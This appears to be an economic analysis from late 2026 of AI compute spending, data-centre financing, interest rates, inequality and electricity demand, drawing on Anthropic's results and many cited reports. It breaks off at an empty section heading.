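Anthropic's revenue was $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in that quarter, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, it would have spent about $2.5 billion in the same quarter of 2025. This gives m = 16.95/2.5 = 6.8 and s = 10/16.95 = 0.59, and their product is 4.

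| Revenue next year per dollar of computing (m) | Growth in spending if s stays at 59% | Share of revenue needed for fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 6.8 | 4.0-fold | 59% |
| 3 | 1.8-fold | 133% |
| 1.5 | 0.9-fold | 267% |

If m fell to 3, a company that wanted to keep growing fourfold would have to spend a third more on computing than its revenue, and investors or lenders would have to cover the difference. If m fell to 1.5 and the company had no outside funding, its spending on computing would shrink.

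Anthropic's sales also grew because of better algorithms and computing power it added during the year, so m does not measure how much revenue an extra dollar of computing causes. The equation is still useful for checking whether forecast spending would need outside money, and how much.

### When expectations replace earnings

Anthropic's revenue was about $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and its computing bill was about 1.8 times that, so outside money had to cover the difference. Revenue then grew 12-fold in a year while computing costs grew fourfold, so the investors' expectations proved right in this case.

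Spending can also fall while revenue is rising if investors lower their expectations. Suppose a company has revenue of $10 billion and investors expect this to triple next year. They are willing to fund computing worth 60 per cent of next year's expected revenue, so the company spends $18 billion. Revenue then only doubles, to $20 billion, and investors now expect growth of 50 per cent. Expected revenue is again $30 billion, so spending stays at $18 billion. If they instead expect growth of 20 per cent, spending falls to $14.4 billion.

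*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models a similar loop for the whole economy. AI makes the owners of capital richer, they save more of their wealth, and the extra saving makes further investment cheaper to fund. High share prices can help the economy build a much larger stock of capital, but a self-fulfilling loss of confidence can cause a crash. Either outcome is possible with the same technology, so rapid growth in investment is not enough to predict which will happen.

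Investors can reduce their risk by committing money in stages. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* suggests that investors would rather increase investment tenfold and check the returns than pay for a thousandfold increase at once. Spending can then grow at most 3.2-fold a year if each tenfold step takes two years to build and judge, or 2.2-fold if it takes three.

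### Revenue, costs and cash flow in late 2026

Anthropic disclosed its third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its application to sell shares to the public. Its revenue growth had slowed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Rijo (2026) attributes the loss to short-term computing contracts in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

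Anthropic has also committed to buying $895.4 billion of computing. Anthropic would take 22 years to spend this at its current rate of about $40 billion a year, or about two and a half years if its spending keeps growing fourfold a year. The commitments make sense only if Anthropic expects its revenue to keep growing very quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing spending is growing more slowly, at threefold a year.

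Xinhua reported that Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. Forecasters should not add such figures from different companies together, because when Anthropic rents computing power from a cloud company that buys its chips from Nvidia, some of the same money passes through the accounts of all three.

The largest cloud companies will invest about $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to forecasts cited in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026). A rise from $800 billion to $1 trillion is 25 per cent growth, whereas the baseline for late 2026 assumed that spending on chips doubles each year. If performance per dollar also rises 1.25-fold, the computing power these companies buy would grow 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. If spending instead grew by 50 per cent, as TrendForce forecasts, computing power would grow 1.9-fold.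 Growth could be higher if chips take a larger share of the budget or other buyers expand faster.

Whether companies can afford this spending depends on their operating cash flow, the cash that their business brings in before they invest. 许, in *AI狂飙背后的“债务黑洞”*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports Bank of America's forecasts for eight large builders of AI data centres. The middle row of this table is the difference between the other two:

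| Period | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2028 | $3.3 trillion | $3.7 trillion | −$0.4 trillion |
| 2029 to 2030 | $3.3 trillion | $3.2 trillion | +$0.1 trillion |
| 2026 to 2030 | $6.6 trillion | $6.9 trillion | −$0.3 trillion |

A shortfall of $0.3 trillion over five years looks manageable, although dividends, share buybacks and acquisitions raise it to $0.8 trillion. This forecast depends on growth in capital expenditure slowing sharply, to about 11 per cent a year, with yearly spending averaging $1.23 trillion in the first three years and $1.6 trillion in the last two. A forecaster therefore cannot assume both a shortfall this small and computing power that keeps growing 2.5-fold a year.

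Other forecasts of a cash flow recovery depend on the same assumption. The rating agency S&P expects negative free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) at six large companies in 2026 and 2027 and no recovery until 2029, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026). S&P generally assumes in its models that revenue growth speeds up in 2028 while capital expenditure slows. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, forecasts a low point of about −$200 billion in 2027 and a recovery on a similar schedule.

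### Borrowing and the Federal Reserve's $3 trillion

Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing between January and October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Lichtenberg (2026) reports these figures from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. Such debt made up about 31 per cent of the bonds that non-financial companies with good credit ratings issued in 2026, up from less than 6 per cent in 2023.

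Brill, who manages bonds for the investment firm Invesco, calculates that hyperscalers' debts have risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024 and their yearly earnings by $323 billion. But he measures earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Depreciation, the yearly cost of equipment wearing out or becoming obsolete, is one of the largest costs of owning AI chips, so leaving it out makes the new debt look easier to repay than it is.

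The most widely quoted figure for AI companies' obligations, more than $3 trillion, comes from the section "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout" in the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026. The figure covers Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The Fed counted over $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started and over $2 trillion of purchase contracts and guarantees, none of which appears as debt on the companies' balance sheets. In a speech on 16 November, Fed governor Michael Barr called the total a "potential maximum nominal value". It includes the full amount of payments due many years from now, and the Fed warns that it is not directly comparable with debt.

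In *How to Read an AI Headline*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) recalculated the total from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion. Leases made up $1.14 trillion, purchase and supply contracts $1.93 trillion, and guarantees for other companies $115 billion, or about 4 per cent. Some of the contracts are only loosely related to AI. Alphabet's $707 billion of purchases, for example, includes energy and content.

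Most of the $3 trillion is therefore future spending that the companies have promised. Adding it to forecasts of capital expenditure and running costs would count much of the same money twice. It is more useful as a measure of how hard it would be to cut spending quickly. Barr said that these obligations had grown faster than recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026), and 许 reports an increase of $1.3 trillion in three months.

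### Chip makers' guarantees and circular deals

Smaller companies that rent out AI chips often cannot borrow cheaply, because lenders doubt that they will earn enough to repay. Chip makers can solve this problem by guaranteeing the chips' future value. For example, a company might borrow $8 billion to buy $10 billion of chips, which serve as security for the loan, and the chip maker might guarantee that the chips will be worth at least $3 billion in four years. If the company then fails and the chips sell for only $1 billion, the chip maker pays the lender the missing $2 billion.

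Nvidia also guarantees some customers a minimum income for six years, according to 许. Broadcom guaranteed $31 billion of the notes in a $35 billion debt deal with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. The guaranteed notes pay 5.75 per cent interest, while notes without a guarantee pay 8.5 per cent. The guarantee explains only part of the difference, because holders of the unguaranteed notes would also be repaid after the other holders if the borrower failed.

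Analysts call a chip sale circular when the chip maker also invests in the customer. 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, reports that the Federal Reserve found this arrangement to be common. The chip maker's money helps the customer buy chips, which adds to the chip maker's revenue, and the higher revenue encourages investors to put more money into both companies. The chips may still earn a good return, but the sale is weaker evidence of demand for AI than a sale to a customer who pays with money earned from users.

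The guarantees are also most likely to cost the chip maker money when its sales are falling, because a drop in demand for AI would also make customers default and used chips lose value. The amounts guaranteed are growing quickly. In August 2026, after the period covered by the Fed's chart, Nvidia signed a guarantee of up to $105 billion for a data centre campus in Ohio. This nearly doubled the total guarantees counted by Cape Fear Advisors, to $220 billion. Bank of America estimates that Broadcom alone could guarantee about $370 billion of chip value by mid-2029 if its financing programme expands to 20 gigawatts of data centres.

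A forecaster can divide chip sales into those that buyers pay for from operating cash flow, those that outside lenders finance at their own risk, and those that depend on the chip maker's support. If the supported sales are growing fastest, total sales overstate the strength of the loop.

### What can slow the spending

Lenders have already slowed the loop once. In July 2026, credit spreads on AI debt (the extra interest borrowers pay compared with a government) widened so much that some companies postponed bond sales, according to 许. Since then, some companies have faced more pressure than others. In late November, the average spread for companies with good credit ratings was still under 0.8 percentage points, Brill reports. But EconoTimes reported in October that the yield on a bond from the AI cloud company CoreWeave had reached 15 per cent.

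The amount of capital available may matter more than its price. Ma reports that OpenAI cut the target for a funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after securing about $11 billion, and that a large European bank was close to the most it could lend to the technology sector. AI-related debt issuance has grown about 1.7-fold a year since 2023. If that continued while other borrowing stayed flat, its share of new highly rated company bonds would rise from 31 per cent in 2026 to 43 per cent in 2027 and 56 per cent in 2028. Many investors limit how much they lend to any one industry, so they would probably demand higher interest well before then.

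Bank of America thinks capital is still ample for companies with good credit, and that electricity, permits and construction may limit the build-out more than money does. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) similarly concludes from Anthropic's plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading AI companies. These arguments are stronger for 2026 than for the end of the decade, when the sums needed would be many times larger.

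Falling prices can also slow spending on data centres. The price of tokens from leading models has dropped by more than half since its peak in June 2026, 许 reports, partly because of competition from cheap open models. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from token use, so the effect depends on how much customers increase their use as prices fall. If a 1 per cent fall in price raises use by 1.5 per cent, halving the price increases revenue by 41 per cent. If use rises by only 0.5 per cent, revenue falls by 29 per cent. Total use can therefore grow quickly while the money available for new chips shrinks.

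AI chips also age quickly. The investor Paul Kedrosky, whom Willison (2025) quotes, contrasts data centres with railways, which last a century. A trillion dollars of equipment with a five-year life has to earn $200 billion a year to recover its cost, compared with $20 billion for equipment that lasts fifty years.

When spending on chips grows rapidly, replacing old chips takes only a small share of it. If chips last five years and spending doubles every year, replacing the chips bought five years ago at their original cost takes 3 per cent of this year's spending. If spending grows by 25 per cent a year, replacement takes a third of it, and if spending is flat, replacement takes all of it. Rising performance per dollar reduces these shares, because new chips with the same computing power cost less.

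### Whether the spending is justified

Revenue from customers is the best evidence that the spending is justified. Anthropic's revenue rose 12-fold in a year, and demand for tokens appears to have grown faster than the capacity to produce them. Tunguz estimates in *The 4 trillion dollar AI data center debt wave* that revenue would have to grow by 55 per cent a year for five years, from about $150 billion to $1.35 trillion, to support the build-out. Amazon's cloud business is growing by 37 per cent a year, Microsoft's by 43 per cent and Google's by 82 per cent, and growth is accelerating. Amazon and Microsoft are still below the required rate, although their AI sales may be growing faster than their cloud businesses as a whole.

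Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use investment to work out what investors must believe. They assume that companies expect to at least break even on their last dollar of investment. They find that this would require AI to add a total of 5 to 58 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030, and to make up 8 to 39 per cent of the economy. These ranges are so wide that the spending could fit either a useful new industry or an economic transformation. The calculation also cannot show that investors are right, since they would spend just as much if they were mistaken.

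The case that AI is a bubble rests on the gap between those expectations and likely sales. Ma reports that the research firm Gartner estimates data centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of the decade to justify their investment, but will bring in no more than $3.6 trillion from businesses and consumers. In a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Storm argues that the industry has bet the US economy on improving AI by adding ever more data and chips. Storm expects the enthusiasm to collapse fairly soon.

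Anthropic's sales are strong evidence against the simplest version of this argument, that few people will pay for AI. They are weaker evidence against Gartner's version, because revenue can grow very quickly and still be less than the chips cost. Shareholders seem more optimistic than lenders. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, consider the risks to the financial system moderate, but note that share prices have risen far above the level that debt pricing implies.

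AI investment could crash even if AI is useful, because companies can overbuild a valuable technology. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the build-out will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That averages 3.63 per cent of US GDP a year, a larger share than the booms in railways, highways or telecommunications. Railway tracks lasted for decades after a crash, but chips bought in an AI boom would lose much of their value within a few years, so a pause in investment would do more lasting damage to the growth of computing.

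### When spending runs into world output

Even if every investment pays off, spending cannot keep growing several times faster than the economy. If Anthropic's computing costs of $40 billion a year quadrupled annually, they would reach $160 billion after one year, $640 billion after two, $2.56 trillion after three and $10.24 trillion after four, in late 2030. The last figure is about a third of the $30 trillion US economy (Klein, 2025, *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP*) and about 9 per cent of world output (roughly $120 trillion a year).

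The next table shows how long it would take to reach different shares of world output from $40 billion, if world output stayed the same:

| Yearly growth in spending | 1% of world output | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 5.8 years |
| 3-fold | 3.1 years | 5.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 2-fold | 4.9 years | 8.2 years | 11.6 years |

Basil Halperin, an economist who co-wrote *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, describes this limit as "running out of GDP". He does not appear to have published the argument in full, but the details have little effect on when spending would reach the limit. If spending grows fourfold a year, a tenfold error in the limit changes that date by only 1.7 years.

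The limit for one company comes sooner than the table suggests, because other companies are buying chips too. Suppose the hyperscalers' capital expenditure doubles every year from $800 billion in 2026. Anthropic's yearly computing bill now equals about 5 per cent of that expenditure. If the bill quadruples every year, it will equal 10 per cent after one year, 40 per cent after three and 160 per cent after five. These percentages are only a rough guide, because rent and capital expenditure differ. But a company can grow faster than its industry only by taking a larger share of it, and Anthropic could not keep doing so at this rate for more than about four years.

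The industry as a whole has little more room to keep doubling its spending. If capital expenditure doubled every year from $800 billion in 2026, it would reach $3.2 trillion in 2028, which fits the forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". In 2030 it would reach $12.8 trillion, more than 10 per cent of world output and over 40 per cent of everything the world now invests, including housing, roads and factories. Spending will therefore probably have to grow much more slowly by about 2029, and the forecasts of about $1 trillion for 2027 suggest that it may slow earlier.

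Once spending reaches a stable share of the economy, it can grow only as fast as the economy does. If world output grows by 5 per cent a year in money terms and performance per dollar by 25 per cent, the computing power sold grows 1.3-fold a year, compared with the 2026 rate of 2.5-fold. Returning to that rate without raising spending's share of the economy would require performance per dollar to grow about 2.4-fold a year, world output to double every year, or both to grow much faster than they do now.

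## What AI growth would do to interest rates and wealth

If AI made the whole economy grow faster, it would also change the interest rates at which companies borrow to build data centres. A household that expects to be much richer next year has little reason to save, because an extra dollar will be worth less to it then than now. Borrowers therefore have to offer more interest to persuade it to lend. The standard rule is

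r = ρ + γg

- r is the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation.
- ρ is impatience, the extra weight people give to this year over next year.
- g is the expected growth of consumption per person.
- γ is curvature, the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by 1 per cent.

With impatience of 1 per cent and curvature of 1, growth of 2 per cent implies a real rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent implies 31 per cent. At 30 per cent growth, consumption rises from 100 to 130, so an extra dollar next year is worth 100/130 = 77 cents today, or 76 cents after allowing for impatience. A lender therefore needs about $1.31 next year for each dollar lent now. If curvature is 2, growth of 30 per cent implies a real rate of 61 per cent.

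A risk of human extinction also raises interest rates, because people save less for a future they may not live to see. A 1 per cent yearly risk has the same effect as people discounting the future by an extra percentage point a year out of impatience.

Higher rates would affect some parts of the AI build-out much more than others. The next table shows the equal yearly payments that would repay $1 trillion with interest over the life of the asset:

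| Real interest rate | Chips lasting 5 years | Power plants lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 billion | $20 billion |
| 3% | $218 billion | $39 billion |
| 31% | $418 billion | $310 billion |

Raising the interest rate from 3 to 31 per cent roughly doubles the yearly cost of chips but multiplies the yearly cost of power plants by eight. A forecast of explosive growth that assumes today's interest rates will therefore greatly underestimate the cost of long-lived equipment.

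### What low rates imply about AI

In January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this rule to test whether investors expected transformative AI, meaning AI that greatly changes living standards or threatens human survival. The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), argues that long-term real rates should rise if investors expect AI either to accelerate growth or to cause extinction. Because real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, the economists concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

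The argument works better against near-certainty than against a modest probability. Suppose the real rate is 3 per cent without transformative AI, and that with it growth jumps from 2 to 30 per cent in 20 years' time. With impatience of 1 per cent and curvature of 1, a 30-year bond would pay:

| Chance of the jump | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
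| 100% | 12.3% |

The yield barely moves at first because the bond's price averages what its payment would be worth in each possible future. People who have become enormously rich would value the payment very little, so nearly all of the bond's value comes from the futures without explosive growth. Other influences on yields could easily hide the effect of a 10 per cent chance of explosive growth.

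Markets can also be wrong for a long time. An investor who expected an AI boom could bet against long-term bonds, but might wait many years to be proved right and would gain nothing if AI caused human extinction.

Another objection, made in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth can take different forms. The rule assumes a richer future has more of the same goods. If growth instead brings new goods, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, people may want to save more to afford them.

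The rule also doesn't account for gains that reach only a few people. The economist Caleb Maresca models an economy in which AI automates most human labour. Growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent, yet the safe interest rate falls to almost zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). If the gains go mainly to people who own shares, everyone else may expect to become poorer and buy safe bonds for protection. But in Maresca's earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, which could push interest rates up well before then.

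### How bond yields react to new models

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked at changes in yields instead of their level. They chose 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They followed the yields of ordinary and inflation-protected US government bonds from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after. More than half of the dates fell in 2025, so they used a regression to separate the effects of releases that came close together.

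Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. To see how often chance would produce such a fall, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, they got a p-value of 0.04 for a shorter window of 15 trading days on each side and 0.13 for the full window, which alone would not be enough to rule out chance.

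They also divided the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 that seemed to be good news for AI progress, with p-values of 0.007 and 0.04 for the two windows.

This is the opposite of what the simple rule predicts if better AI means faster growth. With a curvature of 2, the average release would have to reduce expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in expected growth would total 1.47 points, most of a rich country's normal growth. Andrews and Farboodi find these figures surprisingly large and consider other explanations,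 including Maresca's and Caballero's idea that AI makes wealthy people richer, which leads them to save more.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around the release of closed models, which only their developers can run or rent out, but rose around the release of open models, which anyone can download. That would fit Maresca's explanation if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely.

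The evidence still rests on few events. When Andrews and Farboodi leave out any three dates, the results keep the same direction but can lose their statistical significance. They also found no systematic response in the S&P 500 share index or in Nvidia's share price, which is odd if the releases contained important news about the economy's future. The study supports the view that investors pay attention to AI, but forecasters cannot use it to estimate how much growth investors expect.

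### Real rates in late 2026

Real rates are no longer low. The US 10-year real yield was 2.91 per cent on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). The 30-year real yield was around 3 per cent in August, close to an 18-year high (Robertson, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026).

With impatience of 1 per cent and curvature of 1, a real yield of 2.91 per cent implies expected growth of 1.9 per cent a year, so the yield can be explained without investors expecting anything unusual from AI. But it could also reflect some chance that growth will jump from 2 to 30 per cent in five years, if the yield would be lower without that possibility. The implied chance is about 12 per cent if the 10-year yield would otherwise be 2 per cent, and 23 per cent if it would otherwise be 1 per cent.

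These figures are based on attributing the whole gap between 2 and 2.91 per cent to AI-driven growth. Strategists at the bank ING attribute only about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because it has raised growth expectations, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). If AI also accounted for only a fifth of the gap, the implied chance would be about 2 per cent instead of 12.

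ING thinks inflation and government deficits matter more. But *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the rise in 10-year yields since February was in real yields. *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive* (Phillips, 2026) notes that inflation expectations contributed only 0.06 points of a 0.72-point rise in the five-year yield in the month to late September. Inflation could still matter indirectly, if investors expect central banks to respond by raising interest rates faster than prices rise.

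Some analysts take the rise in real yields as a sign of stronger expected growth. Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, reports that JPMorgan Private Bank thinks investors may be anticipating an AI productivity boom. But heavy borrowing also raises real yields, even if lenders expect no boom. AI companies are borrowing much more than before, but still far less than the US government, whose deficit is about $1.9 trillion.

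Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, argues that the deficit is the main cause of high long-term yields. If AI investment had been holding yields up, he would have expected them to fall when AI shares fell in early November, but they hardly changed. One week is a weak test, particularly since Andrews and Farboodi found that good news about AI lowered yields. Yields can also move a good deal within days. *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the 10-year real yield then rose from 2.63 to 2.92 per cent between 6 and 16 November.

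Three models attribute much of the 2026 rise in Treasury yields to higher expected short-term rates, though their estimates of the term premium differ (EconoTimes, *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise*, 2026). The term premium is the extra yield investors demand for holding a long-term bond instead of a series of short-term ones, and it would rise if they were worried about too many bonds. The models' results therefore fit a strong economy or stricter central banks somewhat better than a surge in debt.

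AI investment can also crowd out other investment before it raises rates much. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that spending on data centres pushes rates up, but weaker investment in housing offsets this for now. Taken together, the evidence suggests that investors are not confident of explosive growth within a few years, though they may see a modest chance of it.

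### When wealth keeps compounding

The interest rate on safe bonds may be a poor guide to what the owners of AI companies earn. In Maresca's 2026 model, the extra return on shares over safe bonds grows from 6 to more than 20 percentage points, so shareholders would become rich while people with money in the bank would gain almost nothing.

Returns normally fall as capital accumulates, because people can use only so many machines. Suppose 100 machines earn $10 each, or $1,000 in total. If doubling their number reduces the earnings of each to $4, the owners' total income falls to $800, and workers gain because they have more equipment. If earnings per machine fall only to $9, the owners' income rises to $1,800. Returns can stay high indefinitely only if machines do not need scarce workers, for example because robots can build and run other robots.

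The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel apply this to inequality in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. In 2013, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to become more concentrated because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when accumulating capital lowered returns and raised wages. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which supports the view that capital in the US has not been a good substitute for labour. But they expect full automation to remove this check on inequality, so that almost all income eventually goes to the owners of capital.

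Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and probably more than 0.9 for shares. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. Ordinary savers also have little access to private companies, whose share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

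Differences in saving matter much more when returns are high. Suppose two families start with the same wealth, but one reinvests 90 per cent of its returns and the other 50 per cent. At a return of 5 per cent, the first family is 2.6 times as rich as the second after 50 years. At 30 per cent, it is about 140 times as rich.

Trammell and Patel conclude that only a progressive global tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality. A single country would struggle to tax capital heavily on its own, because investors could build their new factories elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and, after the first raises its tax, reinvests all returns in the second. At a return of 5 per cent, the second country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about eight years. At 30 per cent, this takes only a year and a half.

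In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) disputes the claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a global capital tax is essentially the only remedy. The first claim depends on whether any valuable work will still need people. Trammell and Patel accept that if some does, demand for it could rise sharply and labour's share might even increase. They have since acknowledged that a consumption tax could also equalise after-tax income, though they think it would slow growth in much the same way as a capital tax.

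Another criticism is that the essay assumes people will still own the capital. In a reply to it, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI systems are more likely to end up owning it, because they will know more than people about new kinds of investment. The co-author also doubts that democracy would survive to tax anyone once governments no longer need human workers or soldiers. Trammell and Patel think people could keep political power because they would still be able to cause destruction, but the co-author points out that this would also give governments a reason to control them. These objections make today's distribution of wealth a less reliable guide to the distant future, but they don't make equality more likely.

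### Trading by similar AI systems

Market prices are most informative when they combine many independent judgements. If 100 traders make independent errors of similar size, the error in their average is a tenth as large. If they use similar AI systems and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging removes only 29 per cent of the error. Traders with similar systems may also all try to sell at once, which would make a fall in prices steeper.

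The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that exchange-traded funds run by AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while typical actively managed share funds took more than a year. Some of the AI funds traded even more during the market turmoil of March 2020, which could mean they sold together. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that firms relying on the same few models might take similar positions and amplify shocks, but this was a concern about the future rather than a measured effect.

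In experiments from a Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), language models followed the crowd less often than people had in earlier versions of the same experiments, and relied more on their own information. But instructions to maximise profit could lead them to herd. Regulators could check whether firms that use the same model trade more alike when prices are falling sharply than in calm weeks.

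## Adding electricity, water and materials

Companies that can pay for chips still need electricity to run them. The amount follows from an identity:

electricity use = computation × energy per computation

Computing capacity has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that leading AI chips become 1.3 times as energy-efficient each year. If the chips stay equally busy, their electricity use grows about 1.9-fold a year (2.5/1.3) and doubles about every 13 months. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) similarly finds that data centres' power needs have roughly doubled every year.

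As a check, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months and the record for electrical power every ten. Computing power has therefore grown 3.3-fold a year and electrical power 2.3-fold, so energy efficiency at the largest sites has improved about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, 2.5-fold growth in computing would require 1.75-fold growth in power.

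Algorithmic efficiency does not belong in this identity because it reduces the number of computations in a task, not the energy per computation. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. That figure applies only to a forecast that counts tasks, so dividing 2.5 by 10 here would wrongly suggest that AI's electricity use is collapsing.

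The IEA estimates that AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, a smaller increase than 1.9-fold. If the stock of computing power grew about 2.6-fold, energy efficiency would have had to improve 1.7-fold in a year, unless more chips stood idle or many of them run in buildings that the IEA does not class as AI-focused. A lengthening delay between selling chips and switching them on would also explain the gap, and long waits for grid connections make that plausible. A fixed delay would not, because electricity use would show the same growth as sales, only later.

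### Why the total grows more slowly

US data centres as a whole used 76 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2018 and more than 200 TWh in 2025, according to *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026). Their share of US electricity demand rose from 1.9 to 4.8 per cent. Their electricity use grew by about 15 per cent a year, far less than the 90 per cent that the identity gives for AI chips.

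Both figures come from a report published in 2024, so the 2025 figure is a projection, and it may be too low. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 176 TWh for 2023, which implies growth of 18 per cent a year from 2018. Reaching only 200 TWh in 2025 would mean growth had slowed to 7 per cent a year during the AI boom.

Most of the gap between 15 and 90 per cent has a simpler cause. For most of this period, data centres mainly ran websites, company software and storage, which grew slowly. Suppose AI starts with 10 per cent of the electricity and grows 1.92-fold a year, while everything else grows by 5 per cent:

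| Year | AI | Everything else | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 19 | 95 | 114 | 14% |
| 2 | 37 | 99 | 136 | 20% |
| 3 | 71 | 104 | 175 | 29% |
| 4 | 136 | 109 | 245 | 40% |
| 5 | 261 | 115 | 376 | 53% |

The total grows superexponentially even though neither part does. A forecaster who extended the first year's 14 per cent growth would expect a total of 193 in year 5, about half the true figure. Someone who noticed the rising growth rate might wrongly attribute it to a feedback loop. Separating AI from other computing avoids both errors.

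The world figures show the same mixture. The IEA estimates that all data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, up 17 per cent, and expects AI-focused centres to triple their use by 2030. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* notes that they would then use about as much as all other data centres combined. These projections imply that AI-focused centres used roughly 160 TWh in 2025, a third of the total. They accounted for about three quarters of that year's growth.

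| Projection | Period | Electricity use | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres, world | 2025 to 2030 | 485 to 950 TWh | 14% |
| AI-focused centres, world | 2025 to 2030 | 160 to 475 TWh | 25% |
| All data centres, US | 2023 to 2028 | 176 to between 325 and 580 TWh | 13% to 27% |

The US range equals 6.7 to 12 per cent of the country's electricity in 2028. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026), in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*, also cite a projection of 9 to 17 per cent for 2030. Total US electricity demand grew by 0.1 per cent a year between 2005 and 2019, and by 1.7 per cent a year between 2020 and 2025. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts growth of close to 2 per cent in 2026, led by data centres, air conditioning and industry.

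Ostrovsky calculates that US AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts (GW) by 2030 if the present trend continues. Running constantly, they would use 876 TWh a year, almost as much as the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use. The IEA, however, expects equipment shortages to slow the growth of AI-focused centres from 50 to 25 per cent a year. Choosing between these forecasts is mostly a matter of judging how long it takes to build a power supply.

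### How past projections fared

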